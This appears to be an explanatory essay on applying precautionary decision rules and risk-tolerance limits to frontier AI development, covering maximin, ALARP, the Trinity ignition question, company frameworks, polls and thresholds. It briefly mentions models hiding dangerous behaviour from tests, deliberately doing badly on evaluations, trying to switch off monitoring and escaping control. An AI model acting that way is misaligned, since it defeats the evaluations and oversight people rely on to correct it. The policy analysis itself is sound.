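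Regulators can avoid both extremes by deciding which mistake they would rather make. Scientists would usually rather miss a real effect than announce a false one, because false results mislead later research. A regulator may reasonably prefer false alarms. Toxicologists, for instance, usually set a limit for people by taking the dose that seems acceptable in animals and dividing it by 100. This is a cautious default until they know more, not a claim that people are 100 times more sensitive.

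A call for precaution can also be vague about the remedy. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the harm and repairing it afterwards. Nobody can repair extinction, which rules out the last. Choosing the most effective precaution also requires some understanding of how the harm would come about, which people lack. Training in stages, for example, works well if dangerous behaviour appears gradually, but much less well if a model can hide it from the tests.

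### Sunstein's objection

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called weak versions like Rio's sensible. He rejected strong versions in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because "it leads in no direction at all". Inaction, regulation, and everything in between create risks, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids every option.

The philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a rule that excludes any option with a nonzero chance of an outcome worse than some limit c. If c is set at or slightly above the value of extinction, the rule leaves no options. It excludes training the larger model because that might lead to a loss of control, and it excludes not training it because a future pandemic might kill everyone when a better model could have found the vaccine.

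People who want faster AI development make two more realistic claims of this kind. The first is that forgoing advanced AI will leave people to die of diseases it could have cured. The Wingspread wording covers any harm to human health, so under it a halt is as objectionable as the training run. Limiting the damage condition to existential catastrophe avoids this conflict, because humanity can recover from even a very large number of deaths from disease. But the principle then gives those deaths no weight, so someone has to account for them in another way.

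The other claim is that if democracies stop, an authoritarian state will take the lead. This is harder to answer because a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent could also be an existential catastrophe. Narrowing the damage condition therefore no longer helps, and we have to weigh the evidence for each danger. For the dictatorship to come about, the rival must keep developing AI, succeed, control what it builds and use it to impose lasting rule on everyone else. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is very hard to control should doubt that the rival would control it, in which case winning the race only changes who causes the disaster. That reply is weaker against someone who mainly fears misuse, because a dictator who misuses AI has by definition kept control of it.

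Much also depends on whether one country halts alone or several halt together. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers the treaty against superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Wrongly refusing to sign would lead to human extinction, while a nation that wrongly halted would lose the economic, scientific, medical and military benefits and might fall behind countries that didn't sign or that cheated. A treaty that its members could enforce would remove much of the danger of falling behind, so the argument that a halt would let authoritarian rivals get ahead is far stronger against one country stopping alone than against a joint halt.

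Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle only seems to give guidance because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they notice what a technology might destroy and forget what it might have provided. They also assume that nature is benign, neglect probabilities, overlook the side effects of regulation and fear whatever comes easily to mind. With AI, that last habit could make people worry more about the diseases it might help cure than about a global catastrophe, because almost everybody knows someone who has died of cancer and nobody has seen an AI system cause such a catastrophe.

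In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read answers that real caution means considering every side of a decision. Staying at home forever to avoid traffic isn't cautious, because lack of exercise is dangerous too. Read seems right, but he concedes a good deal to Sunstein, because people who have to judge which option is cautious on balance need some way of comparing the dangers.

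### Gardiner's conditions, applied to AI

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. The first either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is plainly better.

As a general rule, maximin is much too timid. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first to avoid a loss of 1 in the worst case, even if the chance of getting 15 is 99 per cent. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, three of which come from the political philosopher John Rawls:

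1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
2. The people choosing care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Reliable probabilities seem to be lacking for AI risk, given how widely the estimates differ. Sunstein agrees in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), asking on what basis anyone could choose between 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent for the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years. He also points out that uncertainty usually has bounds. If everyone accepted that a risk was between 1 and 5 per cent, they could do a good deal of ordinary cost-benefit analysis without a more precise estimate, but for AI people dispute the bounds as well.

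Critics have most reason to dispute the condition about gains. Gardiner thinks climate change meets it, because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein doubts this, and expects eliminating the worst cases for AI to sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". In Jones's model, the condition could hold for extra wealth but not for longer lives.

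There are two ways to defend the condition. The economist Jonathan Aldred reads it as saying that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them, which many people would accept about the death of everyone. But people accept small risks of death for modest benefits, as when they drive, so it is hard to believe that any chance of extinction, however small, outweighs every possible gain. The better defence is to compare the training run with a delay instead of with permanent abstention. A healthy person might care little about losing two years of benefits to a delay, though someone with a terminal illness would care a lot.

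Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, but the condition also requires the cautious option to guarantee an acceptable outcome. Anyone who expects a halt to end in a permanent dictatorship will deny that a halt meets this requirement.

A threat can be credible without being likely if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as a plausible mechanism or a close precedent. AI systems have already pursued goals their developers did not intend, and a large share of AI researchers take extinction seriously. Although experts such as LeCun deny that loss of control is realistic, this evidence is enough to make it a credible threat, unlike the vengeful God in Pascal's wager.

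The case for applying maximin to AI is therefore good on three conditions but weak on the one about gains. *There is no core to precaution (2009)* questions the whole approach. It argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's single principle.

### One decision, three answers

Maximin ignores everything except the worst outcomes. Minimax regret is a rule that also counts missed opportunities. An action's regret in a given situation is the gap between its result and the best result that any available action would have produced. If w(c, s) is the value of action c in situation s, the two rules are

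Maximin: choose c to maximise minₛ w(c, s)

Minimax regret: choose c to minimise maxₛ [max_d w(d, s) − w(c, s)]

Here d ranges over all available actions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes maximum regret as the most an action can fall short of the best choice. The two rules agree only in special cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes, though people sometimes confuse them.

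For the larger training run, the company can start now, train in stages with tests along the way, or not train the model. In this example, the tests will catch a dangerous model in time, at some cost. The values are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

| | Start now | Train in stages | Don't train |
|---|---|---|---|
| People could control the model | 100 (0) | 60 (40) | 0 (100) |
| The model would escape control | −1,000 (1,000) | −50 (50) | 0 (0) |

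The worst outcomes are −1,000 for starting now, −50 for training in stages and 0 for not training, so under maximin the company should not train. The largest regrets are 1,000, 50 and 100 respectively, so under minimax regret it should train in stages. Calculating expected value requires a probability that the model would escape. If that probability is 1 per cent, starting now is worth 89, training in stages 58.9 and not training 0, so under expected value the company should start now.

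Under the expected value rule, training in stages becomes the best choice once the chance of escape exceeds about 4 per cent. If a disaster is valued at −10,000 instead of −1,000, that threshold falls to 0.4 per cent. A higher chance of escape or a worse disaster doesn't change the choice under the other two rules, which ignore probabilities and had already ruled out starting now.

The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke think minimax regret expresses precaution better than maximin because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because, to him, precaution means avoiding the worst. Maximin also requires less information, since people need only rank the outcomes from best to worst. Minimax regret requires them to say how much worse one outcome is than another, which is difficult when one of the outcomes is extinction.

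Both rules' recommendations depend on which possibilities the table includes. If the tests might miss the danger, training in stages has a worst outcome of −1,000, the same as starting now, and both rules recommend not training. Neither rule accounts for the tests making disaster less likely. If the table also includes a situation in which a rival will set up a permanent dictatorship (also worth −1,000) unless the company trains its own model, the result is the paralysis Sunstein describes. All three options then have the same worst outcome, so maximin cannot choose between them. The largest regrets are 1,000, 1,000 and 1,100, so minimax regret can rule out only the option of not training, and that by a small margin.

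### Narrower principles

Sunstein would keep the idea of precaution but limit its cost. For catastrophic harm, he finds it plausible that a society should be somewhat more averse to risk than expected value implies. It might pay $2 billion to remove an expected loss of $1 billion, for example, but not an unlimited amount. For irreversible harm, he argues for paying extra to keep options open while people learn more. Irreversibility can also be a reason not to wait, as with greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for a century.

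Before following maximin, Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. People can often roughly answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. He imagines a society that faces many potential catastrophes of unknown probability and many serious dangers it knows are likely. If it spends everything on eliminating one of the potential catastrophes, it has nothing left for dangers with a 90 per cent chance of happening. Similarly, a government that spent its entire safety budget on AI would have nothing left for pandemics.

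*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments (2023)* argues that the precautionary principle should rest on giving more weight to bad outcomes, even when their probabilities are known, rather than on a dislike of unknown odds. On this view, someone certain that the risk of extinction was 2 per cent could still reasonably demand more protection than an expected-value calculation would justify.

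To avoid the paralysis, the philosopher Daniel Steel starts from the rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats, and adds that the remedy must be proportional. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proportional remedy must meet two demands. Consistency means that the principle must not also recommend against the remedy, and efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent remedies.

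Suppose the knowledge condition is a scientifically credible way for the harm to happen, and the remedy is for one country to stop AI development permanently. The remedy fails the consistency test if there is an equally credible way for it to produce a lasting tyranny. A joint pause, or training in stages inside secure facilities, might pass. If both would meet the safety target, efficiency is a reason to choose the cheaper one. Steel's method can therefore recommend a remedy even when acting and not acting are both risky, although people will still disagree about which scenarios are credible and whether a remedy would meet the target.

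Steel also has historical evidence that precaution is worthwhile. He found that in supposed examples of excessive precaution, regulators had often done nothing. Where they had acted, the rules were mostly narrow, cheap and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in responding to real dangers, by contrast, had repeatedly caused serious and lasting harm. This is a good argument for inexpensive AI rules such as mandatory testing, but it has little bearing on a long global halt, which would cost far more than the rules Steel studied.

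### The argument from ruin

The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argue for precaution on the ground that some losses make recovery impossible. A gambler might be offered a bet with a 99 per cent chance of increasing the stake by half and a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it. Each bet has an expected return of 48.5 per cent. But a gambler who always stakes everything has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 bets, and about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500. The expected winnings after 500 bets are enormous because the few gamblers who survive become extremely rich, but nearly all are ruined.

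Humanity has only one future, so it cannot average the results of many. If every new generation of frontier models carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and two generations appeared each year, the chance of surviving 50 years would be 37 per cent, even if each release looked worthwhile by itself.

Read adds that ignorance strengthens the case for precaution, because the less people know about a system, the worse its worst case could be. He has in mind fat tails, where extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, gives the example of the US stock market, where a bell curve would predict a largest monthly gain of around 16 per cent over 150 years, but the actual largest gain was 50.3 per cent. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, a fat enough tail makes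 the expected cost of climate change infinite. Extinction limits the loss, but the expected cost then depends heavily on where analysts set that limit.

The argument from ruin is strongest against repeated gambles whose danger never falls. If safety research halved the risk with each generation of models, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent however long development continued. Stopping AI would also leave humanity exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which carry their own risks of ruin. Read's point about ignorance applies most clearly when the possible gain is small and the possible loss has no clear limit. That may be true of greenhouse gases, but with AI, people also don't know how large the benefits might be.

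Past uses of such arguments are another reason to apply them carefully. Taleb and his co-authors used theirs against genetically modified crops, which Gardiner also considered a good case for precaution. The political theorist Jon Elster once applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein observes that both examples now look badly out of date. They show how easily people can mistake an unfamiliar technology for one that threatens ruin, though they don't refute the reasoning, since a gamble can be unwise and still turn out well.

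### Precaution in AI regulation

Some lawyers argue that international law already obliges states to take precautions against AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) regard the precautionary principle as a general principle that binds states, and they argue that the human right to life obliges governments to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. Together these would require governments to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI even without scientific agreement on how large it is.

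Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and the US government has declined to recognise a universal version. Even if the principle does create a duty to regulate AI, a country could claim to have met it by requiring safety tests just as well as by banning large training runs.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published on the legal website Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) made the case for precautionary AI rules. The computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil had argued that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson replied that governments already regulate pandemics and climate change without precise probabilities. He argued that when a new technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe, governments should use maximin, which means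 choosing the option with the least bad worst case, and regulate before the costs and benefits become clear.

Tokson also argued that the estimates have some basis in evidence. AI already outperforms people in some areas, there are many examples of systems pursuing the wrong goals, and humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. He said most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more, though in the 2023 survey, whether a majority did so depended on how the question was worded.

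Tokson's two arguments are in tension, because the better the estimates are, the less reason there is to use a rule designed for cases without estimates. Maximin also supports stricter measures than he does. He supported California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models but left some chance of disaster, whereas maximin would favour a ban if a ban removed that chance. His conclusion is easier to defend with Steel's principle, which requires a proportionate remedy.

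Howell (2024), by contrast, argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that rules made in advance cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. She considers some harm inevitable while society learns about AI, and prefers rules for particular uses, combined with remedies after harm occurs. That approach is reasonable for a faulty medical chatbot, but no remedy is possible after human extinction.

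The strongest case against the precautionary principle comes from Phillips-Robins, who takes extinction risk seriously and wants US agencies to do more about it. He argues that deep uncertainty is not a useful idea for policymakers, because they have to choose and every choice implies a probability. In the payoff table above, a company that starts now is acting as if the chance of escape were below 4 per cent. Limiting the principle to plausible threats still requires someone to decide how probable a threat must be to count as plausible. And because hardly any policy removes the worst case entirely, officials cannot use maximin to decide which precautions to take or how much to spend. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to start with a numerical cost-benefit analysis and add a careful argument in words whenever the result depends on tiny probabilities of huge losses.

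He is right that maximin cannot set a budget, and that refusing to name a probability doesn't make a decision neutral. But the probability that a choice implies is not evidence about the world. Elster illustrated this by asking whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. A political scientist could be made to give a number, but nobody would act on it.

A cautious option can be attractive even without an agreed probability, if it does reasonably well across the disputed range. In the table, training in stages is worth about 30 less than starting now if the chance of escape is 1 per cent, but 59 more if it is 10 per cent. Someone who couldn't choose between those forecasts would have a good reason to train in stages, unless the tests were unlikely to catch a dangerous model.

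## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Even a cautious rule needs a risk tolerance, which is the level of risk that a decision-maker or a society will accept. Regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have published numbers for it, but AI companies mostly have not.

### The British bands

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions. Some risks are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for sites that could have major accidents, traces this scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. HSE later extended the scheme to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, after more than 150 organisations and individuals had responded to a draft.

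The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It considers a risk below one in a million per year broadly acceptable for both groups.

A company in the middle region must keep reducing the risk as far as is "reasonably practicable". HSE takes the meaning of that phrase from a court case about whether a mine's owners should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it. In practice, a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

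Suppose a plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year. Over 30 years, that is 0.3 expected deaths. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, removing the risk is worth £600,000. A £1 million measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British duty might well require it.

The same duty would be very demanding for AI. Cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent eight million expected deaths, which would be worth £16 trillion at the same rate. The duty would therefore require almost any safety measure a developer could afford, as long as there was good reason to believe it would reduce the risk by that much.

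### From one person to eight billion

Limits on individual risk are a poor guide to disasters that kill many people at once. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would only just reach HSE's limit for each member of the public, yet it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year. Regulators therefore also use frequency curves, which set lower maximum frequencies for accidents that would kill more people.

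HSE proposed one point on such a curve, based on the risks that society had tolerated from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. To extend the limit to N deaths, we can write

F(N) = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / N)ᵃ

F(N) is the highest acceptable yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly this limit falls as N grows. Multiplying N by ten divides the limit by 10 when *a* is 1, and by 100 when *a* is 2, as in a guideline the Netherlands has used for hazardous sites.

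| a | 50 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 130 billion billion |

The limit in the top row is far too lenient, because it allows the same risk of extinction as of an accident that kills 50 people. Even so, a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 adds up to only 2 per cent over a century. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent within 100 years is well above that. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100 is below it, but is about 40 million times the limit in the second row.

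The curve shows that most published estimates of AI risk are far above anything safety regulators allow elsewhere, but it can't settle what the limit for extinction should be. The last two rows give the same limit for an accident that kills 50 people, while their limits for one that kills everybody differ by a factor of 160 million, and regulators have no experience with accidents of that size to help them choose between the two. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise the way companies use such targets even for ordinary industrial risks.

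The curve also applies to a single site and doesn't account for what the site produces. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of roughly one in a million per year. That is 800,000 times the second row's limit of 1 in 800 billion. If advanced AI could protect people from asteroids and pandemics, refusing to build it might leave humanity further above the limit than building it would. Nobody could show that an AI system met that limit, since even aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is too low to test directly.

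### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, a few physicists had to think about what risk of extinction was acceptable. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division of the American atomic bomb project, described the episode in an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. His colleague Edward Teller had asked whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy from each fusion might cause more fusions until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

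Teller, Emil Konopinski and a colleague later studied the question in more detail. Their report, LA-602, is dated 1946, a year after the first test. They reasoned that the fire could spread only if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Where they were unsure of the physics, they assumed the worst, for example that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. They still found that losses always exceeded gains, and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage from their report. At the most dangerous temperature, losses were about 1.6 times gains, and reaching it would have taken far larger bombs than anyone was then planning.

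LA-602, the 1946 report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, gives a physical safety margin rather than a probability of disaster. A margin is better evidence than a guess at the odds, but it is only as good as the theory behind it. LA-602 describes its own argument as complex and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis, and calls further work highly desirable. Eight years later, bomb designers badly underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion because they had left out a reaction.

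The famous number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan gives a figure about nine times smaller, slightly less than one in three million, and presents it as the calculated risk rather than as a limit.

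Bethe rejected both the number and the story, saying that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance of igniting the atmosphere. He had once been slightly less categorical, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. So it is doubtful that Compton ever set a limit.

If he did, the limit was not especially strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths, and that chance was about 700,000 times what the curve with a = 1 would allow in a year. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any known chance of it. Whatever he said, a small group made the decision in secret for everyone on Earth.

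In May 2025, Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate a comparable figure before they build superintelligence: the probability that people lose control of it. He named this probability the Compton constant and estimated it at above 90 per cent. He hoped that if several companies published their figures, governments would find it easier to agree on joint safety rules.

The comparison with 1942 is too generous to the AI companies, because physicists then had equations for the energy that burning air would gain and lose. Nobody has equivalent equations for loss of control, so the companies' estimates would mostly be based on opinion. Publishing them would still be useful, because a company that put the chance at 5 per cent would have to explain in public why it was going ahead.

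### Imposing a risk on other people

HSE's risk limit for workers is ten times higher than its limit for the public. The usual justification is that workers know about the danger, are paid to face it and can leave. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* also recognises that society may want to control risks it considers unfair. Consent and fairness therefore matter as well as the expected number of deaths.

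Sven Ove Hansson, the philosopher who prefers maximin, has developed this idea furthest. He asks who faces a risk, who benefits from it and who decides. In mountaineering, the climber does all three. With frontier AI, a few executives and investors decide and could become extremely rich, while the danger extends to people who will never use the product and to children too young to have an opinion.

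Hansson starts from the idea that you have a right not to be exposed to danger by other people. Taken strictly, that right would forbid driving, since any driver might hit a pedestrian. He therefore allows an exception when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and many of them also drive.

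Defenders of AI development can reply that people already live with risks they never agreed to. Countries allow driving without every pedestrian's consent, although road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year, or roughly 1 in 8,500. An extinction risk of 1 per cent per century would put each person in slightly less danger than that each year.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands unanimous consent, but the comparison with traffic works only for each person's individual risk. After road deaths, society can still compensate families and lower the speed limit, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do either. Hansson's exception also requires that the system work to everyone's advantage. AI might meet that condition if the medicines and wealth it produced reached people everywhere, but a promise to share them is weaker than an enforceable claim to them. Companies would also need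 to show that a slower, safer route could not provide much the same benefits.

It is harder to say whether a benefit to some people can justify a risk to everyone. Suppose AI would give 80 million dying patients 40 more years each, but would also have a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, who have about 40 years left on average. The gain and the expected loss are both 3.2 billion years of life, so comparing them does not settle whether the risk is justified.

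Some philosophers, following T. M. Scanlon, compare the strongest objection any one person could make to each option instead of adding up gains and losses across people. A patient denied treatment loses 40 years, while a healthy person exposed to the risk loses only 0.4 years in expectation, so the patient's objection is stronger and would prevail even if there were only one patient. Gambling with the whole world to save one person is plainly wrong, so this method fails here if it is applied only to each person's expected loss. If it is applied to what people would lose once the disaster had happened, everyone has an objection as strong as the patient's, and the number of people affected matters again.

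### What companies say they will accept

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed examination of company policies. It scores the documents in which 12 companies describe how they manage catastrophic risk, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A criterion scores 0 per cent if the document doesn't mention it and 100 if the company meets it to the highest standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

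Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which means many of the low scores are not due to a lack of known methods.

Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI named a lower level of harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind said its levels for misaligned AI were exploratory, so it attached no explicit acceptance criteria to them. For comparison, the curve with a = 1 would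 limit an accident killing 1,000 people to once in 100,000 years.

Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies had a process for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators about how much risk to accept. Eleven of the 12 companies scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for referring to research and to information shared through industry forums, though this is not really public consultation. All 12 scored zero on justifying departures from the risk levels that other industries accept.

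The company usually makes the final decision itself. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for "accepting residual risks", though its board can reverse their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, and a trust outside the board receives their reports.

These scores measure written promises, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a brief document. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Some of the documents have since changed. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 version dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, with a long public explanation. But the zeros for consulting the public are probably accurate, because a company could hardly have done so without anyone noticing.

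A comparison of eight companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reached a similar result. It found no public framework from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for dangerous weapons knowledge. xAI did set numerical limits. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The institute points out that xAI connects neither number to a particular threat or safeguard. A model could therefore pass both tests without anyone knowing how likely it was to cause a disaster.

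### What the public would accept

In a poll of Americans by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

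Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent preferred that companies slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

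No majority thinks that building AI is wrong in itself. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 per cent rejected the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6 per cent agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it.

Few of these questions measure how much risk people would accept. Someone who wants slower development might fear a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, a 20 per cent chance, or only the loss of their job. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey that asked 933 Australians about the trade-off directly. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. For someone with 40 years left, a 1 per cent chance of death is an expected loss of 0.4 years, so refusing means turning down a gain nearly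 50 times as large, besides the benefit to the climate.

Eighty per cent would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the catastrophe is extinction, the delay would save an expected 360 million lives. On the most optimistic view, AI medicine would end all deaths, so the delay would result in about 620 million deaths. Most respondents therefore seem to reject either that optimism or the idea that extinction is only as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Some may not have done the arithmetic, since people often answer questions about small probabilities inconsistently.

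Noetel, who worked on the survey and favours regulation, also reports that 94 per cent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. His claim that AI is 4,000 times riskier is less useful, because he compares the danger of one flight with the danger from AI by 2100, and the multiple depends on how he converts one into the other. The answers about trade-offs are better evidence, and they suggest that many people would set a limit well below 1 per cent, even when the promised benefits are large.

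### Who should set the limit

People agree much more about caution than about who should enforce it. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports that eight in ten American voters favoured a careful approach but disagreed over who should regulate. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults who should determine the development of highly advanced AI, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies.

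AI companies have a duty to reduce the risks of their systems, but that doesn't give them the right to decide how much risk other people must bear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for addressing the risks. The argument for letting companies set the limit is that they know their systems best and can act within hours. But they also profit from going ahead and fear losing to their rivals, and 74 per cent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

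Regulators have less to gain than developers and can apply one limit to every company. In polling for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. But regulators depend on developers for much of their information, and they have no special authority on questions of value. Even good evidence that a risk is about 1 per cent can't settle whether that risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants at the AI Action Summit meeting saw such value judgements in every threshold and warned that precise numbers can hide them.

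One argument for letting legislatures decide how much risk is acceptable is that their members can lose an election over the choice. In Britain, Parliament wrote the duty to reduce risk into law, the courts interpreted it, and the Health and Safety Executive proposed numbers and invited comments. *Managing risks to the public*, a UK government publication, tells officials to involve the public as well as carry out technical analysis. AI laws have not gone as far. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds, and the EU's code of practice tells companies to define acceptable risk and justify the definition. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

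A national legislature also faces a problem with AI that it doesn't face with chemical plants, because most of the people at risk live in other countries. The US Congress represents about 4 per cent of the world's population and has no authority to accept a risk of extinction for the other 96 per cent. Only an international body could come close to representing everyone exposed, though many of its members would be governments their people did not choose. It would also be slow, and powerful countries could ignore it. A more modest start could be a treaty that sets a maximum risk no member may allow its companies to exceed, with inspectors to check. Without a treaty, the few countries that host frontier developers set the limit for everyone, either by law or by leaving the choice to the companies.

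## Thresholds that trigger action

Once someone has decided how much risk is acceptable, developers still need to know when a model is approaching that limit. A threshold is a point, chosen in advance, beyond which a developer must do more, such as tighten security, restrict who can use the model or stop training. Companies and governments have based thresholds on several measurements, which differ in how early they give a warning and how easily a developer can stay under the threshold.

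### What a threshold can measure

A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", and SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, and a risk threshold is a limit stated directly as a probability and size of harm. An incident threshold depends on what has already gone wrong. A developer might promise to halt a training run after the model's second attempt to switch off its monitoring.

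| Threshold | Earliest warning | How a developer could stay under it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training starts | Train more efficiently |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Test weakly, or train the model to do badly on the test |
| Risk | At any time, if someone can estimate the risk | Choose optimistic assumptions |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Define incidents narrowly, or fail to look for them |

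Compute is easy to measure, and a regulator can ask about it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a poor guide to danger. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a developer can build an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the compute.

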